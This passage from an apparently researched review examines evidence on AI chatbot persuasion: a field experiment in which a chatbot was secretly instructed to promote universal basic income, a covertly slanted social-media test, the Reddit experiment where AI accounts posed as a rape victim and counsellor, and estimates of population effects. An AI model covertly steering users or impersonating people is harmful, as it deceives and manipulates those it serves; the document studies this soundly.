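| Change on a yes-or-no item (95% confidence interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The yes-or-no item was about a payment of $1,500 a month, and neutral answers counted as "no". The first two rows use the average of answers to three questions about guaranteed income.

The covert effect is statistically significant only under the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The study is therefore modest evidence that covert persuasion worked, but much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In the weekly surveys, the researchers detected no effect in any single week and no sign that one was building up.

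The comparison favours the open conversation in that people gave their views immediately after it, while some people in the covert group had last read about UBI weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

### From everyone assigned to the people reached

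The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people whose chatbot never mentioned UBI. To estimate the effect on the people it reached, the researchers divided by the difference that assignment made to exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points:

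effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

In a group of 100, the 49 people who encountered no argument add nothing to the average, so the other 51 must have moved by about twice the average. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate is 0.00 to 0.14 SD.

This calculation uses only the random assignment, unlike a direct comparison of people who encountered an argument with people who didn't. But it assumes that the hidden instruction affected views only through conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its side. If vaguer mentions also had an effect, 0.07 SD is slightly too high. Dividing instead by the 60% who encountered any mention of UBI gives about 0.06 SD.

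### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

The people the covert chatbot reached moved about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation, so how rarely UBI came up does not fully explain why it failed.

The remarks were probably too weak. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised UBI, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The remarks also appeared in answers about something else, so people could use the answers and ignore the remarks.

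Some of the difference may also be due to the effect fading over time. About a quarter of final-survey respondents had had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.10 SD, or about 0.14 SD for the people reached. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and people's own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup.

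More remarks did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but views did not change more among people with more predicted openings. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter, because both averages are low and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the effect.

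### Forced and natural conversations

An earlier test on the same service helps separate the effect of hiding the persuasion from the effect of waiting for a chance to persuade. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave a random half of them a balanced account, while for the rest it had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to mention any harms unless asked. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

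| Situation | Who chose the subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument about UBI | Researchers | 0.36 SD |
| Covert slant about social media | Researchers | 0.17 SD |
| Covert remarks about UBI, people reached | User | 0.07 SD |
| Covert remarks about UBI, everyone assigned | User | 0.034 SD |

The topics and comparison groups differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, covert slant had a clear effect when the whole conversation was about the slanted topic. It mainly changed beliefs about the evidence, such as whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Support for banning under-16s from social media barely changed.

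Survey experiments guarantee a conversation on the chosen subject. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 such conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In an example consistent with this, from Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), one campaign in the 2026 midterms used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% replied.

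The UBI study came closer to natural use, but it still paid people to keep chatting and encouraged conversations about the economy.

### What users noticed

Compared with people using the ordinary chatbot, people in the covert group rated theirs as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and as trying harder to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). All four differences only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence for them is modest. The covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did, and there was no detectable drop in how many messages they sent, though the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay.

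The influence was detectable, but most people probably didn't detect it. The average rating of bias rose by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. If the hidden instruction lowered nobody's rating, at most 12 in 100 people can have raised theirs by a full point. Only 60% of the group encountered UBI, so that would be up to a fifth of the people exposed. The researchers did not ask participants what the chatbot was promoting, so the detection rate is unknown, and some of the people who sensed a bias may have been wrong about its direction.

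The open conversation raised ratings of bias by 1.28 SD, about ten times as much as covert persuasion did, but it also changed views about ten times as much. For each unit of change in views, the covert chatbot therefore seems to have caused about as much suspicion as the open one (0.12 ÷ 0.034 = 3.5, against 1.28 ÷ 0.36 = 3.6). This comparison is rough because the covert effect on views is so uncertain.

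### What the study could have missed

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the audit-size formula. The standard error of the covert effect was 0.018 SD, so the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.05 SD (2.8 × 0.018).

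The estimate of 0.034 SD is below that. If it is exactly right, a repeat of the study would get a statistically significant result only about 60% of the time, even with the same one-directional test. For the yes-or-no item, the standard error was 1.36 points, so the smallest reliably detectable change was about 3.8 points. Reliably detecting a one-point change would take about 37,000 people instead of 2,566.

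Some features of the study probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be elsewhere. UBI is a low-profile issue with supporters in both parties, so views on it should be fairly easy to change. The payments and suggested topics also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

Other features of the study probably made the chatbot less persuasive than one in everyday use could be. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks. They also knew they were in a study, and the consent form told them they might encounter persuasive information. In experiments on political persuasion, people were harder to persuade when warned that an AI might try to influence them.

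The restrained instruction may matter most. A company could tell its chatbot to use far more than 11% of the openings and make longer arguments. This would probably persuade more people, but more would also notice. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages from the covert group, and a model that predicts which answers users prefer scored these replies lower than the covert ones.

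### Voter guides and a secret experiment on Reddit

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, studied a chatbot with no hidden goal before the November 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to use either the chatbot or the state's official voter guide to answer questions about a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini and took its information from the same guide.

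People with the chatbot answered 89% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 76% of people with the guide. About a week later, when nobody could look anything up, the two groups did equally well. Participants could keep using their source in the meantime, but only about one in seven did. This is another sign that people use a political chatbot much less when a task doesn't require it.

The data from Ash and colleagues are too imprecise to support their conclusion that the chatbot did not change how people voted. The estimated effects on "yes" votes were 1, 9 and 9 percentage points for the three measures, with standard errors of about 6 to 7 points. The study could reliably detect only changes of roughly 16 to 19 points, so it could easily have missed an effect on one voter in ten.

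A second voter guide may have affected people's choices. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, those who used an AI guide chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. They also rated the guide as unbiased, but people who didn't notice a slant would also rate it that way.

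The most successful covert persuasion took place on Reddit. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and give an award to comments that change their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there for four months. Comments based only on the post won an award 17% of the time, and those that also used personal details an AI had inferred from the poster's history won 18% of the time. The rate was 9% for comments by a model trained on earlier award-winning comments and 3% for human comments.

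The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the study because the researchers randomised only which kind of AI comment a post received. They picked posts that an AI could answer without recent knowledge, chose the best of 16 drafts for each, and dropped more than half of the posts because they were later deleted. An award is easy to give and doesn't show how far someone's view moved.

The forum's users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The researchers hid who wrote the comments but not the aim to persuade, since everyone on the forum expects replies to argue against them. Some accounts also used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that one posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

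Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised and that the university gave the lead researcher a warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. After this response, few universities are likely to approve persuasion experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part. Asking for consent is clearly right, but it makes people more alert than they would be at home.

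### When the user asks the question

A person who asks a chatbot which pension fund to choose gives it an immediate chance to influence them, whereas the UBI chatbot had to wait for one. The chatbot can slant the recommendation itself, which is the part the person wants to read. The person may also have no firm view to defend, while participants in the UBI study had stated theirs several times. If the person acts within minutes, the influence has little time to fade.

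A commenter discussing Free Systems' analysis of political conversations made a similar point about voters. People presumably look up what they are unsure about, so an answer they seek out may change their preferences more than information a researcher shows them.

The best evidence from everyday use concerns shopping. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. In the week after a chatbot recommended a brand that they had not recently searched for or visited, 7.2% of people searched for it, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. A passing mention raised searches by 1.8 percentage points, less than half as much as a recommendation.

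Rival brands left out of the same answers gained 0.6 points, so general interest in the product explains little of the increase. But the study was not randomised, and some people may already have been interested in the particular brand. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which measures how AI affects shopping, and they did not disclose how many people they studied. The study covered ordinary recommendations, whether or not they were slanted.

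Unlike this study, the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues used random assignment. But the researchers chose the task, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would encounter steering in everyday use.

People may also be more careful about health and money than about books, and the UBI result can't show how much that caution would offset the effect of having asked for the advice. No field experiment appears to have tested secretly slanted advice on health or savings.

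Field experiments usually report an average over all users, which could also hide a large effect on such decisions. Suppose 2% of users ask about pension funds during a study, and a hidden instruction raises the share of them who choose fund A by 30 percentage points. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, which looks negligible. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the users who asked. The comparison stays fair if they count people from their first question about pensions, because the hidden instruction hasn't changed any answers by then and so can't have affected who asked.

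## Estimates of the effect on whole populations

To estimate how far AI advice moves a whole population, researchers can multiply three numbers:

change in the population = share of people who ask × share of them who get leaning answers × effect on each

The estimates in this paragraph assume that every AI answer is biased in the same direction. If 8% of adults ask AI about an election, as Pew found, and each moves by the 1 point that eight weeks of covert persuasion produced, the average shift across the electorate is 0.08 points. If the share is 40%, the broader survey figure, and each person moves by the 21 points that followed one open argument, the average shift is 8.4 points.

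| | Each person moves 1 point | Each person moves 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% ask | 0.08 points | 1.68 points |
| 40% ask | 0.4 points | 8.4 points |

The largest result is 105 times the smallest, although all the inputs date from 2026. If only one answer in ten is slanted, every result in the table falls to a tenth of its value.

Neither extreme is a forecast. For an 8.4-point effect, everyone in the 40%, including people who asked a chatbot about politics once, would have to be given a long argument against their own view and vote straight afterwards. The subject would also have to be as unfamiliar as universal basic income (UBI). Views of well-known candidates are harder to change. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots tested before the 2024 US election changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but seldom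 how they planned to vote.

The 0.08-point estimate is no more reliable. It is the 1-point effect multiplied by 8%, and the confidence interval for that effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That uncertainty alone gives a range of −0.13 to 0.30 points for the estimate. The 1-point effect and the 8% also come from different groups of people.

### Matching the effect to the people

The 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues found is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, but its arguments reached only about 51% of them. Multiplying that average by the share of people who ask therefore reduces the estimate twice to account for people the persuasion didn't reach.

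If every chatbot had the same hidden instruction, the US adult population would move by about 0.5 points, which can be calculated in two ways. About 49% of adults use chatbots, and the average effect across all users is 1 point, so the population effect is 0.49 × 1. Alternatively, only 51% of users are reached, so the effect on them is about 2 points (1 ÷ 0.51), and they make up about a quarter of adults (0.49 × 0.51).

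Neither calculation gives the effect on people who ask about an election. Voters who ask for advice may be easier to influence than the participants in the UBI study, who hadn't asked about the policy. But they could be unusually interested in politics and hard to influence. The effect could be well above 2 points or below it, and only an experiment on people who ask can show which.

People who ask chatbots about politics also differ from the average voter. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a Change Research poll of registered voters, found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on using chatbots for political information. How many people ask also depends on the kind of advice. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of UK voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to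 vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025. These figures are better for estimating the effect of slanted voting recommendations than the number of people who ask chatbots anything political.

### Shared slant and random error

The calculation so far assumes that all the answers lean the same way. If they err in random directions instead, the errors largely cancel out. Suppose a chatbot advises a million people on how much of their savings to hold in shares, and each answer is typically 5 percentage points too high or too low, independently of the others. The error in the average is then about

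5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.005 points

When many people ask for advice, random errors in the advice mostly cancel in the average, but a half-point bias shared by all of it remains half a point. That bias is a tenth of the size of the random error for a typical user, but 100 times the size of the random error left in the population average. The cancellation does not help a person whose advice is 10 points off, who still has the wrong portfolio even if a stranger's is wrong in the opposite direction.

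Real errors are rarely fully independent. If the correlation between any two users' errors is only 0.01, the typical error in the average is still about 5 × √0.01 = 0.5 points, as large as the common lean in the example. An auditor who looked at a few dozen answers would probably not notice a correlation that weak.

The number of providers affects how much of the influence is shared across the population. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025. If ChatGPT leaned one point towards a party and all the other tools leaned one point away from it, the traffic-weighted average would still lean 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 points towards the party. ChatGPT has probably become less dominant since April 2025. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of US adults used it and 24% used Gemini.

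Chatbots are more likely to lean the same way when their leans have a common source, such as similar training text. In the Danish audit, several models favoured the same few parties. Web pages can also be a common source. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one person controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from non-profits, but linked to the site frequently in the second round of tests. The tests show that one outsider can reach the users of several competing chatbots at once, but the quoted figures don't show whether the answers leaned or whether any voter changed their mind.

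Deliberate steering is more likely than accidental bias to cancel out across a population, because rival owners want different things. Some accidental biases may also offset each other, since investment advice differs a lot between models. But if people choose chatbots whose answers match their politics, the net effect could be zero even while each group receives slanted answers.

### What it costs a campaign to reach people

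A political campaign that builds its own chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it, and Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much this costs. In their first survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 points, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect.

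The researchers then tried to recruit people outside a survey with an advertisement on Meta that offered $1 for a conversation with the chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost per vote by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
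|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The "votes" are changes in support for a policy. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the chatbot's range in the journal version is $48 to $75.

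Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of the effect measured in a survey, while the video would keep only 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain when people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%. With the median figure, the video would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per vote. A chatbot should probably lose less of its effect than an advertisement, because people who start a conversation are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues give no reason to think it would lose none, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect.

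The finding on reach is more reliable because the researchers measured it. At the same response rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 votes.

These limits apply to campaigns, but not to the company that runs a popular chatbot or to anyone who can slant its answers from outside. The chatbot already has an audience, so reaching one more person costs them almost nothing.

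### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Researchers can use chatbot outages to observe a whole market's reliance on AI, because everyone loses access at once. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied US share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages, which occurred in trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*. The drop appeared only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day and among institutional investors than among small ones, so much of the drop reflects how professionals work.

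Xiaoxue He studied small investors during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share and interval on the five previous trading days. This removes differences between companies and between times of day. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and they made 6.3% fewer trades.

These drops show the effect of losing ChatGPT only if the outages were unrelated to anything else that affects trading. An outage that followed a surge of users on a dramatic news day would not meet this condition. The researchers could identify the causes of 11 outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none had a plausible connection with the stock market. Leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements barely changed the results.

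In another, less reassuring check, he repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. The t-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) for these false outages were −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, against −2.30 and −2.40 for the real ones. Values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as statistically significant. Trading may therefore have been slightly low even before ChatGPT failed, which would inflate the estimated effect of losing AI. Some investors will have switched to Gemini or Claude, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

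He also tested for herding, here meaning that investors trade alike because they consult the same AI. The idea comes from an older theory of share prices, in which small investors' independent mistakes mostly offset each other but shared mistakes can move the whole market. During ChatGPT outages, share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern in price movements within an industry explained 14.1% of the variation, compared with 20.8% at normal times. Volatility fell by about 9%, and the market-wide part of it fell by 27.5%. When ChatGPT was available, prices also tended to recover within days after small investors sold, which He interprets as a sign of collective overreaction.

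The evidence for herding is weaker than the evidence for reliance. If ChatGPT led small investors to make similar trades, the gap between their purchases and sales should have narrowed during its outages. The study by He found no detectable change in the size of that gap, only that it varied more. The study had no data on individual accounts, so it can't show that the investors who used ChatGPT were the ones trading alike. Even-Tov and colleagues, whom He cites, found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT had reduced herding. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, whereas He sees overreaction.

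None of these studies measures slant. People who depend on ChatGPT would trade less during an outage whether its advice was balanced or it praised technology shares in every answer. To find a slant, researchers need to know what the answers recommended. They could ask ChatGPT about 100 shares every morning, record which ones it favours, and test whether small investors buy fewer of those shares during an outage. This would combine an audit with a natural experiment and would not require access to anyone's conversations.

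Records from an AI company contain the answers users received, but it is hard to separate the effect of those answers from other causes. Researchers who worked with one of China's largest AI platforms studied more than 1.7 million questions about shares. When an answer was positive and users found it useful, the share tended to rise on the same day. One of the researchers, Wu Fan, warns in CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* that the AI mostly reflects the existing mood of the market. Good news in the morning, for example, could produce both the positive answer and the higher price.

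### Using the same method for health

Researchers could compare outages with calls to medical helplines or visits to emergency departments in the same way. The main difficulty is that the effects may be small. Suppose hospitals in one region see 400 emergency patients in a typical two hours. Chance alone makes that number vary by about √400 = 20 patients, or 5%. Researchers could reliably detect only changes of at least about 14% (2.8 × 5%) from a single outage, or about 3% from 20 outages.

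If 15% of those patients would have consulted a chatbot first, and its advice changed one decision in ten, visits would change by 1.5% at most. The regional study would not detect a change that small. With national data on 100 times as many patients, researchers could detect a change of 1.4% in one outage if they could account for weather, holidays and infections. Even then, the visits that advice caused and the visits it prevented would partly cancel out in the total.

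Outages are also less useful for studying health decisions than for studying trading. Someone with a rash can wait two hours for ChatGPT to return, and someone with chest pain can read an AI summary in a search engine. Medicine use changes over weeks, so a longer interruption such as the Italian ban would be more useful. But people can get around a ban, and *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers during the Italian ban, explains how this makes the measured effect smaller. If losing ChatGPT changes behaviour by 10% and a fifth of users keep access through a virtual private network, researchers will measure a change of only 8%.

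### Designs that could measure slant

The launch of ChatGPT is a poor natural experiment because people adopted it gradually. The main comparison in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), for example, stops six months after the launch, before use had become widespread. A later window covers more use, but by then Google was also putting AI summaries in its search results and sending more visitors to Reddit. Other designs have a better comparison group.

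| Design | Main cost | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People donate their conversations | Payments and privacy protection | Which questions people ask and which answers they get | Whether the answer caused a later decision |
| A provider introduces a change in stages | Little for the provider, but it has to cooperate | The effect of the change in everyday use | Which part of an update mattered |
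| Researchers randomly block access to AI | Payments to people who give it up | The total effect of having AI | How much of that effect comes from slant |
| Links to health or bank records | Consent, security and legal work | What people actually did | What the AI told them |

Panels of people who donate their conversations would need to be large. If 8% of adults ask about an election, a panel of 10,000 contains about 800 who do. Paying each member $4 a week for eight weeks, the rate in the UBI study, would cost $320,000. Some people will refuse to share. In the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 326 of the 442 people in the follow-up survey provided data on how much they used ChatGPT, not including what they had written.

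Donated conversations could still support a causal estimate, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Researchers could resubmit a donated question many times and find, say, that the chatbot recommends fund A half the time and fund B the other half. The recommendation each user received was then close to random, so a later difference between users who were told A and users who were told B would reflect the recommendation. This works only if researchers can still use the same version of the model, with the same stored information about the user.

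When a provider updates its chatbot in stages, researchers can compare people who have the update with those who don't yet, with little extra effort. Suppose a provider updates its chatbot in half the country in June and in the rest a month later. If purchases of fund A rise from 30% to 36% in the first half and from 30% to 32% in the second, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. This assumes that purchases would otherwise have changed equally in both halves. The comparison is harder once everyone has the update. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to all users, so *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose in the first group, with no detectable overall fall in ordinary web searches. Households like these may therefore see a slanted AI answer in addition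 to ordinary search results, rather than instead of them.

Zhao and colleagues randomised access to AI in their own experiment. They offered 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI, and blocked more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 SD) and saw more people in person. Some of them asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. This helps show what people would do without AI advice, but a difference between the groups reflects all the effects of using AI. To isolate the effect of slant, researchers have to leave everyone with a chatbot and randomise which version they get.

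Researchers could use records of what people do instead of relying on their memory. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing records to estimate how adopting ChatGPT changed what households did online. For studying advice, the most useful records would be prescriptions, appointments and transfers between accounts. A bank record shows that someone bought fund A, but researchers also need the conversation to know whether an AI recommended it. People willing to share both their records and their conversations may be unusually trusting, and perhaps easier to influence.

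In all these designs, studying only people who ask an AI for advice takes far fewer participants than studying the whole population. Detecting a 1-point change in a choice that divides people roughly evenly takes about 39,000 people in each group. If only 8% of people ask, the same effect becomes 0.08 points across the population, and detecting it takes about 6.1 million people in each group. Researchers would do better to measure the effect among those who ask, then multiply it by their share of the population.

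### Small effects, close elections and slow accumulation

Many researchers expect AI's effect on elections to be small. Simon pointed out in September 2026 that getting people's attention is difficult and changing views they already hold is even harder. Simon's earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that people will find reasons to discount what an AI tells them, as they do with politicians and news media they distrust. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that the large effects some people predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", though its data cover only one country, one election and short sessions.

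Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to laboratory results. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, but Linch notes that the donations were fractions of a pound. Tadepalli goes further and argues that success in studies has not led to any persuasion in the real world.

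These arguments are strong against the idea that campaign chatbots will sway millions of people, but weaker against the idea that slanted advice could influence them. A person who asks for advice is already paying attention, and someone who doesn't notice a slant has no reason to discount it. Small effects could also go unseen, since nobody could pick out a shift of 0.08 points in an election result. Accurate opinion polls wouldn't rule out a larger shift either, because they would include any change in people's views that AI caused before the poll was taken.

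People who worry about close elections accept that the effect may be small. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* calls the 15% of voters who planned to use chatbots "potentially decisive". George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million, so 269 people switching sides would have reversed the result. A shift of 0.08 points would have been nearly 5,000 people. But bad weather or a confusing ballot could also have decided a race that close.

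How often a lean decides a race depends on how common narrow margins are. Suppose winning margins are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points. Moving 0.08% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 0.16 points, which is enough to matter in 0.8% of races. The lean favours the trailing candidate in perhaps half of these, so it would reverse about one race in 250. Moving 8.4% of voters would reverse about two in five. With the smaller figure, it is reasonable to worry that the lean will change a result somewhere in a country that holds hundreds of races at once, but not that it will change the result of any particular race.

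Small effects could also add up over years. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than today's persuasion techniques do, because people spend so much time with them. If so, an AI with ordinary powers of persuasion could have a large effect on people who talk to it for long enough. The result of Zhao and colleagues gives this some indirect support. If AI replaces conversations with other people, it also removes some of the opinions that could have corrected a slant.

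Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. If advice moves someone by 0.1 points every month and nothing fades, the total after ten years is 12 points. If half of the accumulated change fades each month, the total levels off at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 points. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, about 59% of the effect remained after three weeks (0.10 of 0.17 SD). If the same conversation were repeated every three weeks with the same effect each time, the total would level off at about 0.17 ÷ (1 − 0.59) = 0.41 SD. That would be a substantial change, but later conversations on the same subject may well have less effect than the first. The UBI study found no sign of accumulation over eight weeks, but each person had so few persuasive conversations that the study could hardly have detected any.
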